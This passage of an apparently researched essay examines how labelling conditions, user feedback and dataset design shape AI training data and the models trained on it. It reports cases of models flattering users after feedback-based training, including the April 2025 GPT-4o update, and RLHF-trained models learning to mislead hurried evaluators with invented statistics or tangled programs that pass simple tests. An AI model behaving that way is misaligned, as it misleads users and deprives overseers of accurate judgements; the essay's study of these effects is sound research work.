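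Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. People who handled sensitive material, or whose internet connection or battery couldn't support the recording, could apply for an exemption. On 18 June the company learned that staff who didn't need the recordings could open them, and its first fix failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026). Meta halted the programme on 22 June. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations and performance data, though the company said it had no sign of misuse (The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, 2026).

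In mid-September the programme was still on hold. Meta described it as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed. Meta had not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings, and it does not appear to have restarted the programme since.

### What people do when they know about the recording

Meta said it would not use the recordings in performance reviews, so its employees had less reason to alter their behaviour than the labellers in the Outlier complaints. Some employees may not have believed Meta, especially with layoffs coming.

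Employees also had reasons to keep things out of the recordings. When staff raised concerns about Gmail, Meta's chief technology officer replied that it might be best not to check personal email on a work computer. Anyone who took that advice changed her ordinary behaviour because of the software. The pause button could have a similar effect. One pause removes only about 6% of an eight-hour day, but if an employee always pauses when handling disputes about pay, the recordings will contain no examples of that work. She might also hide the methods that make her hard to replace, as in the model by Cullen and colleagues.

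The way someone moves a mouse seems harder to change on purpose, but it can change without their intending it. *A matter of annotation* (2024), a study of data from wearable sensors, cites research in which people walked differently when a researcher was present. Software that runs unseen in the background may affect people less than a researcher's presence does, and they may forget about it after a few weeks.

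Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether Meta's employees worked differently while MCI was running. The protests show that many people disliked the recording, but not whether it changed how they worked, and the suggestion in LeadDev that workers might start to sabotage such data is speculation. Meta could check for a change itself, because European privacy law kept MCI out of its European offices. It could compare how records it already had, such as the times of code changes and messages, shifted after April among American and European staff in the same jobs. That would reveal a change in working habits but not in mouse movements, unless Meta was already recording those before April.

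### Labels made on the spot and from memory

A recording shows what someone did, but not what she was trying to do. If an employee opens three menus before she finds the right command, the recording doesn't show whether she was lost or just looking around. Somebody has to add that information, either at the time, which interrupts the work, or later, from memory.

*A matter of annotation* compared these two approaches for everyday activities. For two weeks, eleven people wore a smartwatch that recorded their wrist movements. They labelled activities such as walking, cooking and desk work on the spot, with a button on the watch or a timer in the fitness app Strava. They also wrote a diary from memory at the end of each day. In the second week they could look at a graph of the day's movements as they filled in their labels.

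In the first week, the diaries missed only 4% of the activities recorded by any method, while the app missed 46%. Four participants refused to use the app or used it only some of the time because of privacy concerns. People using the watch seem to have often forgotten to press the button. But the diaries were less precise, because people rounded start and end times to the nearest five or ten minutes.

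The researchers then trained small models to recognise the activities from the wrist movements. In the first week, models trained on the on-the-spot labels scored up to eight points higher on F1 than models trained on the diaries, despite having far fewer labels. This suggests that a few precise labels can be more useful than many vague ones. However, the researchers seem to have tested each model against labels made by the same method as its training labels, so a model that misses short walks would look accurate on data from someone who never logs them.

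The graph helped people who were used to reading sensor data, but made the labels worse for two of the three participants who were not. These differences are not very reliable, because the study had so few people and most of their time had no activity label. But people forgot and rounded even though nobody's pay depended on these labels, so similar errors in a commercial dataset are not evidence that pay or monitoring caused them.

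### Questions written for a dataset and questions people wanted answered

An older comparison is between two sets of questions, SQuAD (2016) and Natural Questions (2019). For SQuAD, paid workers read paragraphs from Wikipedia and wrote questions that the paragraphs answered. Natural Questions contains over 300,000 queries that people had typed into Google for their own reasons, though paid workers still supplied the answers by marking them in Wikipedia articles.

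A typical query in Natural Questions is about what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for. One SQuAD question is about which motoring club, besides the Automobile Club of Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide". Nobody curious about motoring clubs would phrase it that way, because "the divide" only makes sense to someone who can see the paragraph.

*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) tested how this affects models. It took away the paragraphs, so a system had to search all of English Wikipedia for each answer. One system searched with BM25, a standard formula that favours passages that share words with the question, especially rare words. The other, ORQA, learned to turn each question and passage into a list of 128 numbers and looked for passages whose numbers fitted the question's. Both used the same kind of model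 to pick the answer from the passages they found.

| Dataset | Did the writer know the answer? | Exact answers with BM25 | Exact answers with ORQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 26.5% | 33.3% |
| WebQuestions | No | 17.7% | 36.4% |
| CuratedTrec | No | 21.3% | 30.1% |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 47.1% | 45.0% |
| SQuAD | Yes, and had the passage on screen | 33.2% | 20.2% |

The learned search beat BM25, which matches words, by 7 to 19 points on questions from people who wanted to know the answer, but lost to it on the other two datasets. In those, people who wrote a question with the answer in mind tended to include hints, and people with the passage on screen reused its words, so matching words worked well. It works less well on real queries. For example, the BM25 system answered 56 when asked how many senators each US state has, because it had found a passage about Georgia's state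 senate.

A developer who tested only on SQuAD would have chosen the worse system for real users. But the 13-point gap on SQuAD exaggerates the effect of how people wrote the questions. On a separate set of SQuAD questions that Lee and colleagues used during development, the gap was less than two points. They attribute the difference to SQuAD's 100,000 questions coming from only 536 articles, which makes the dataset unsuitable for training a learned search.

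TriviaQA also suggests that pay was not the main cause. Its questions came from existing trivia collections on the web, yet word matching did well on them too. As with SQuAD, the people who wrote the questions already knew the answers. The idea of a performed response also fits SQuAD poorly, because most of its workers would never otherwise have asked anything about the paragraph, so there was no typical question for pay to distort.

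Natural Questions includes only queries for which Google ranked a Wikipedia article near the top, so it leaves out much of what people search for. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) also found that, in Natural Questions and two similar datasets, around 30% of a sample of test questions repeated or paraphrased a training question, so a system could answer them from memory. One of the other datasets was TriviaQA, so this problem isn't limited to real queries.

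### Prompts from testers and prompts from users

Chatbot prompts raise the same issue. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two large collections of conversations. In LMSYS, people visited a website to compare anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In WildChat, people could use a GPT model for free in return for sharing their conversations, and they mostly used it for everyday tasks.

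Neither LMSYS nor WildChat users were paid. LMSYS conversations were shorter and had more trick questions and vaguely defined tasks, while WildChat users gave longer and more complex instructions. WildChat's prompts also scored higher on an automatic measure of quality. People who set out to test a model evidently ask different things from people who need its help, and people paid to write prompts all day are probably more like the testers.

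The choice of prompts can also change a study's conclusion. When Liu, Zhang and Choi trained a model on answers revised in response to users' complaints, it improved on MTBench, a set of short questions designed by researchers, but not on WildBench, whose longer tasks come from real conversations. A developer who tested only on MTBench would have thought that the method worked. This isn't a clean test of paid against unpaid writing, because the tasks also differed in length and difficulty.

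### Paid preferences and users' reactions

Users also judge answers by clicking a thumbs-up or replying that something is wrong. They have an advantage over paid labellers because they know what they wanted, and a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. But someone who asks which painkillers are safe to combine usually can't tell whether the answer is right, while a labeller with enough time can look it up.

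Some developers use both commissioned data and records of ordinary behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a method for Meta's chatbot in which one reward model is trained on expert annotators' choices between two answers and another on "Love Reactions", which users give by pressing and holding an answer. An answer without a reaction counts as a zero, whether the user disliked it or never thought of reacting. The two kinds of data differ in the people, the questions and the form of the judgement, as well as in pay, so a disagreement between the two reward models could come from any of these.

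Commissioned data and records of ordinary behaviour may agree quite well on average. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, reports that models trained to predict users' reactions ranked successive chatbots much as a preference reward model did. But it also concludes that developers should not train a chatbot directly on such predictions. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer. A chatbot that learned from this would, for example, give a long answer about painkillers without first asking whether the user takes blood thinners. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictions rewarded flattery.

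OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025. On the 25th it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In a post the following week, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a small trial had liked the new model, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Because the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

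As far as anyone knows, these users clicked honestly. Nobody paid them or checked their answers, so their reactions were close to typical responses in the sense used here. Those reactions still pushed the model in a direction that OpenAI did not want.

Unpaid feedback can also be insincere. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than other prompts. In the examples they read, users praised the model for going along with improper requests, and some users in LMSYS praised it to coax it into doing something harmful. Those users were performing for the model to get the answer they wanted next.

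### How noisy is users' feedback?

Liu, Zhang and Choi also tested whether complaints help a model write better answers. They took conversations in which the user had objected to an answer and had a stronger model write two new ones, one from the original question alone and one that also drew on the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. On the LMSYS conversations, it preferred the answer informed by the complaint 19% of the time when it was not given the complaint, and 48% when it was.

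That result looks like poor evidence for the value of feedback, but it depends on the judge. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the judge is at fault. They had a language model plant errors in good answers, such as removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. The same model (the large one in the table below) and a smaller one then tried to improve the answers, with or without feedback on the error. The researchers repeated the exercise with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

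| Answers | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only the cases in which the version with feedback fixed the problem and the other version did not. A good judge should nearly always prefer the fixed answer in these cases. The judge, a strong language model that did not see the feedback, often failed to do so, although the figures count ties as failures.

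The planted errors are convincing evidence against the judge, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. They are weaker evidence about users, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback on it, and few real users know so exactly what has gone wrong. For the real complaints, "fixed" means only that another language model classified the new answer as dealing with the complaint. When a person checked a sample of these classifications, agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The judge may therefore have been right in some of the cases counted against it.

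Much real feedback is also too personal to train a general model on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. The request is reasonable, but a model shouldn't learn from it to give everyone vegan recipes. When they used a language model to filter for complaints relevant to anyone who asked the same question, it kept only 48%. Extracting feedback from conversations adds further errors. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o-mini classified each message as containing praise, a complaint or neither, and it was right only 55% of the time. Some of the noise that researchers attribute to users may therefore come from the software that classifies their messages.

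*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of coding assistants, deals with unreasonable complaints by recording whether each reply from a professional developer was positive or negative and whether it was fair. A complaint counts as unfair if the assistant did exactly what the developer asked. A language model assigns both labels based on the conversation. But the developer may have rejected working code because it clashed with another part of her project, and if she never mentioned that part, the model lacks the information to identify her complaint as fair.

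## What happens when models are trained on these labels

A model trained on thousands of labels averages out much of their random noise but keeps most of any shift the labels have in common. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much each affects the model.

### Guessing and shared shifts

Suppose 55% of labellers' typical responses favour answer A over answer B. A reward model that fits this share exactly scores A higher than B by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the labellers are bored and guess on half the items, A's share becomes 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 50% = 52.5%, and its lead shrinks to about 0.10. If they pay attention but something about the job moves 10 in every 100 choices from A to B, A's share falls to 45% and B leads by about 0.20.

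| Conditions | Share choosing A | A's lead | Chance that most of 11 labellers choose A | Most of 101 | Most of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical responses | 55% | +0.20 | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| Guessing on half the items | 52.5% | +0.10 | 57% | 69% | 94% |
| Shared shift of ten points | 45% | −0.20 | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |

A developer can make up for guessing by buying more labels. After a shared shift, more labels only make the wrong majority more certain.

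Guessing still does some harm, because it makes the worst answers look less bad than they are. If 99% of attentive labellers prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one, the safe answer leads by 4.6 in log-odds. If they guess on half the items, only 74.5% prefer the safe answer, and its lead drops to 1.1. A poor answer that 75% of attentive labellers reject would trail the safe answer by 1.1 without guessing and by 0.5 with guessing. The gap between the dangerous and poor answers therefore shrinks from 3.5 to about 0.6.

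A shared shift need not affect every label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the resulting share as

p₀ + f × δ,

where p₀ is the share who would normally choose A, f is the fraction of labels produced under the distorting conditions, and δ is how far those conditions move the share. If a fifth of the labels come from the end of long shifts and move by 15 points, the total moves by three points. That turns an even split into 53 to 47, a lead of 0.12. It would not reverse a 55% preference, which would require those late labels to move by more than 25 points. Small shifts therefore matter most where people are almost evenly divided.

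Developers usually test a reward model on labels they held back from training. If those labels come from the same project, they contain the same shift, so the wrong model can score higher. In the example with the ten-point shift, a reward model that prefers B would match 55% of the test labels, while one that had somehow learned the typical preference for A would match only 45%.

### Five models from the same tweets

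In their experiment with five labelling layouts, Kern and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, separately on the labels from each layout. Every version used the same 2,250 tweets, with three labels each, and was tested on 750 other tweets. They repeated the training ten times per layout to average out chance differences between runs.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model correctly identifies tweets that have the label and how often it correctly identifies tweets that don't. Guessing would score 50%.

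| Layout that produced the training labels | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, tick all that apply | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 79.4% | 69.6% |

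The layout used to collect the training labels changed model accuracy by two or three points. The test labels came from all five layouts, four of which asked separate questions. Models did no better when their test labels came from the same layout as their training labels, so the mix does not seem to have penalised the single-screen model unfairly.

Kern and colleagues also compared the models' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure interpreted much like kappa. On offensive language, the four models trained on labels from separate questions agreed more with one another (0.86 to 0.90) than with the single-screen model (0.68 to 0.75). The majority labels behind these predictions agreed less, with alphas of 0.70 to 0.74 among the four layouts and 0.63 to 0.66 between those layouts and the single screen. Training seems to have removed much of the random disagreement while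 keeping a good part of the difference that the single screen caused.

The predictions for hate speech showed no such division, with agreement between 0.75 and 0.84 for every pair. The size of the effect on offensive language is also hard to judge, because the study doesn't report how much two models would differ if different people had labelled the tweets using the same screen.

### Shortcuts in written examples

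People who write examples can leave stronger traces in a model than people who choose between answers. The best-known case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, published in 2015. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model then had to read the caption and one of the sentences and identify which of the three types the sentence was.

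Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It classified 67% of them correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored about 53%. Workers had often written false sentences by adding "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was asleep, and true ones by replacing "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors".

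None of these sentences is wrong, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would have had no reason to reject them. But they made models look better than they were. The best of three leading systems scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on items that the classifier could solve without the caption and 72.7% on the rest.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted these habits to write quickly. The example in the instructions probably contributed too. For a scene of two dogs running through a field, its true sentence described "animals outdoors" and its false one described pets on a couch. There was no comparison group of unhurried or unpaid writers, so we can't tell how much of the pattern came from pay.

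A later study suggests that the task itself produces many of these shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI instructions to three language models, which work without pay or deadlines. A BERT classifier that saw only the resulting sentences guessed 86% to 96% of the labels correctly, compared with 72% for the human-written sentences. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its false sentences. The shortcuts were worse in these models' sentences than in those written by hurried people, though newer models may write more varied sentences.

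Removing the easy examples afterwards doesn't necessarily help. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer deletes every false sentence containing "no", the word will then appear mostly in the other two categories, which creates a new shortcut. Giving such examples less weight may work better. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) does this for examples that a model can confidently classify without the caption. Turning the method off lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points, but that test can't show the full benefit because the same shortcuts work on SNLI's test items.

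Models can also learn the habits of individual writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which a few people wrote a large share of the examples. One person wrote 24% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and BERT could identify that person's questions with an F1 of 0.8. Including the writer's identity with each question raised the model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%.

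Geva and colleagues then kept all the questions by certain writers out of the training data. For five groups of people who had written few OpenBookQA questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random samples of the same size. Each group had only about 40 to 130 questions. In a separate test with the most prolific writers, moving some of a writer's questions into the training data raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points, so the questions were not simply harder. The effect was much weaker in MultiNLI, which had 380 writers and 400,000 examples.

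A writer's personal style isn't necessarily a performed response, since she might write the same way for fun. But if a project keeps only its fastest or best-rated writers, their habits will appear in more of the data. Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on examples by people who wrote none of the training data.

### A bonus for fooling a model

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) come closer to a full test by randomly assigning people to different conditions and then training models on what each group wrote. Mechanical Turk workers earned 75 cents for reading a short Wikipedia passage and writing five questions about it. Some only wrote questions, while others also saw a model try to answer each question and earned an extra 15 cents whenever it failed, so they could double their pay.

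The bonus group, who were trying to fool BERT, wrote fewer questions beginning with "when" or "who". In samples of 1,130 questions, the ordinary group had 148 "when" questions and 220 "who" questions. A random sample from the bonus group had 103 and 182, and a sample of questions that had fooled BERT had 50 and 159. The workers had probably noticed that the model was good at dates and names.

Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each source. The results below are for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. The last column shows results on an existing set of questions that other workers had written to fool a RoBERTa model.

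| Training questions | Exact answers on SQuAD | Exact answers on questions written to fool RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group | 66.4% | 12.8% |
| Bonus group, random selection | 65.4% | 21.3% |
| Bonus group, only those that fooled BERT | 60.0% | 21.9% |

Training on the bonus group's questions made the model much better at other trick questions and slightly worse at SQuAD. When the researchers used BERT instead, it did significantly better on nine of twelve other datasets after training on the ordinary questions than after training on the bonus group's. The exceptions included DROP, whose question writers had also tried to fool a model.

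The experiment shows that working conditions can change a dataset enough to change the model trained on it. It doesn't isolate the effect of pay, because the bonus group also had a model to play against. An unpaid group with the same model would have shown whether people look for its weaknesses just for the challenge. Such bonuses aren't necessarily a mistake. A developer who expects users to attack a chatbot may want these questions, but should probably mix them with ordinary ones.

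### Answers that pass a three-minute check

Preference training adds another difficulty because it rewards the model for whatever evaluators approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training.

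The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements than for incorrect ones.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
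|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on votes from a public chatbot website | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. Some reading answers now cited invented statistics or argued more consistently for the wrong choice. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

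The time limits applied to the people judging the finished models, not to those who supplied the training labels for the reading task. The study therefore shows that hurried evaluators miss errors that training has made more convincing, but not that hurried labelling caused those errors.

The programming result is mainly evidence about shortcuts in the reward itself. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues noticed that people judged programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write tangled programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at their tasks and misled people far less often. If a developer used the ten-minute judgements as labels for another round of training, the faulty programs that people had accepted would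 be labelled as good.

To test time pressure directly, researchers would give similar labellers either three minutes or thirty for the same pairs of answers, train a model on each set of labels, and have experts judge both models without a time limit. Wen and colleagues used small models, with about seven billion parameters. Later models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

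Labellers can pass on a bias even when they aren't hurried. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. They also cite a mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues of when this bias makes a chatbot more agreeable. In the simplest case, that happens when agreeable answers score higher on average among those the chatbot already tends to write. A bias in the labels may have little effect if the chatbot rarely writes the kind of answer the bias favours.

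### The rater state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that labellers under prolonged stress come to prefer answers that immediately comfort the user, validate whatever the user feels, and delay practical advice. If many labellers work for the same company with the same distressing material and schedule, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and a chatbot trained on those preferences might become unusually emotional with people in distress.

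The paper presents this as a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, with little direct evidence from people who rank chatbot answers. Nobody has shown that strain shifts labellers' preferences in the proposed direction. A strained labeller might just as plausibly lose patience with long, sympathetic answers and prefer short ones.

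The arithmetic is on firmer ground. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics to show how much less information a large workforce provides when its members resemble one another:

effective number of labellers = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Here N is the number of labellers, n is the number in each group that shares conditions, and ρ is the correlation between labels within a group. With 1,000 labellers in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the project's estimates are about as precise as those from 48 independent labellers. The correlation doesn't cause a shift, but it makes one harder to measure. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because no one has measured this correlation for preference labels.

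The proposed audit would use 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and borderline cases between emotional support and refusal. Software would measure features such as the validation-to-redirection ratio, (V + 1)/(R + 1), where V is the number of sentences that affirm the user's feelings and R is the number that turn to advice or resources. An answer with five affirming sentences and one sentence of advice scores 3. If the hypothesis is right, scores should be high for distressed users and ordinary for neutral questions. A chatbot trained simply to be friendly should be about equally warm across all the prompts.

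The proposed pilot would compare three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model. It could show whether the measurements work, but it can't test the hypothesis about people, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons in Tulu's training. Even a positive result in a commercial chatbot could reflect a deliberate choice by its developer. A decisive test would need company records or a controlled experiment to check whether a labeller's preference for validation grows with her exposure to distressing content.

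### Carelessness or a minority view?

The simplest remedy for bad labels is to exclude the labellers who produce them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that filtering out inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, though this figure needs careful interpretation.

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people each rated 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose mostly borderline requests for the dataset, so verdicts should flip more easily than in ordinary data. Ghafouri and colleagues split the labellers at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They then repeatedly drew five people from each half and from the whole group, and compared the majority verdicts.

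The paper's appendix reports that using only the consistent half of the labellers changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the effects of two opposite filters. The paper doesn't explain the calculation or report how many verdicts would change after removing a random half of the labellers, which would be the natural comparison.

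The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. For each labeller, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of her ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance they would expect in a random selection of her ratings. They treated a result near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

A labeller who rates every request about self-harm 90 and every request about privacy 30 would score 0 and look perfectly consistent, because her ratings don't vary within either theme. Another who rates research questions 20 and requests for dangerous instructions 90, whatever the theme, would score close to 1, even though she applied a clear rule and read each request carefully. PluriHarms includes both mild and severe requests on similar subjects, so a filter based on this measure could remove people who judge the request and keep those who react to the topic.

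The less consistent half rated requests about 13 points lower on average. These labellers may be more permissive, or some may have clicked at random, which would pull their averages towards 50. Traits such as age, income and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent, which suggests that the filter doesn't remove a particular demographic group, but it could still remove a point of view. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse rated requests as more harmful, while more educated, male and liberal labellers rated them as less harmful. These differences were systematic, though such traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation.

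Ghafouri and colleagues found better evidence of inconsistency in ratings of near-identical items. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of requests that meant the same thing, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

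Filtering out labellers who often disagree with others is riskier. If 30% of careful labellers share a minority view on a set of contested messages, each labeller in this minority will agree with a randomly chosen careful labeller 30% of the time. Someone who guesses by flipping a coin will agree 50% of the time. The filter would therefore remove the minority before the guessers, which is one more reason to test for carelessness on items with obvious answers.

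Liu and colleagues' self-consistency check, which repeats some items to see whether each person gives the same answers, avoids that risk. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Their recommended minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person is enough to find someone who guesses constantly, but not to separate good labellers from slightly better ones. If a labeller repeats her answers 90% of the time, her score on 20 repeats will typically vary by about seven percentage points by chance.

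Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether any of these filters produces a better reward model. To find out, a developer would need to train on both the filtered and unfiltered labels and compare the results.

### Modelling people and their working conditions

A developer can keep everyone's labels and model the differences between people. Li and colleagues found that predicting each person's ratings separately was significantly more accurate than using one consensus rating for everyone. Modelling people separately preserves minority views, but the developer still has to decide whose views a public chatbot should follow.

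A model of individual labellers can't separate their opinions from lasting effects of the job. If a labeller always overrates threats because she fears hidden tests, the model will represent the overrating as her opinion. To separate the two, the developer needs labels from the same people under different conditions.

With such labels, the Bradley-Terry formula can include the conditions. Suppose labellers favour longer answers when they are tired. The lead of A over B could then be

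rA − rB + c × t × (length of A − length of B),

where t is 1 for labels from the end of a shift and 0 for the rest, and c is the extra weight that tired people give to length. If A normally leads by 0.20, B is one page longer and c is 0.4 per page, B leads by 0.20 at the end of a shift. Training on an equal mixture of the two kinds of label without recording the time would make A and B look equally good. A model that knew the time could estimate c, and the developer could then set t to 0 when scoring new answers.

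This correction works only if the project assigns items to different times at random. If labellers leave the longest comparisons until last, the model's estimate of the effect of tiredness may reflect the difficulty of those items. The correction also covers only the features the developer thought to include. Kern and colleagues recommend deliberately varying the layout within a project, which would provide the comparison needed to estimate the effect of layout.

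Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but identify the labeller less reliably, and they usually omit her breaks, her workload and the material she saw earlier. A developer could estimate some of these from the order and timing of the labels. The company also knows each project's layout, time limit, pay scheme and type of check, and could easily store them with every label. It doesn't need screenshots or keystrokes, and collecting them could give labellers another reason to change their answers.
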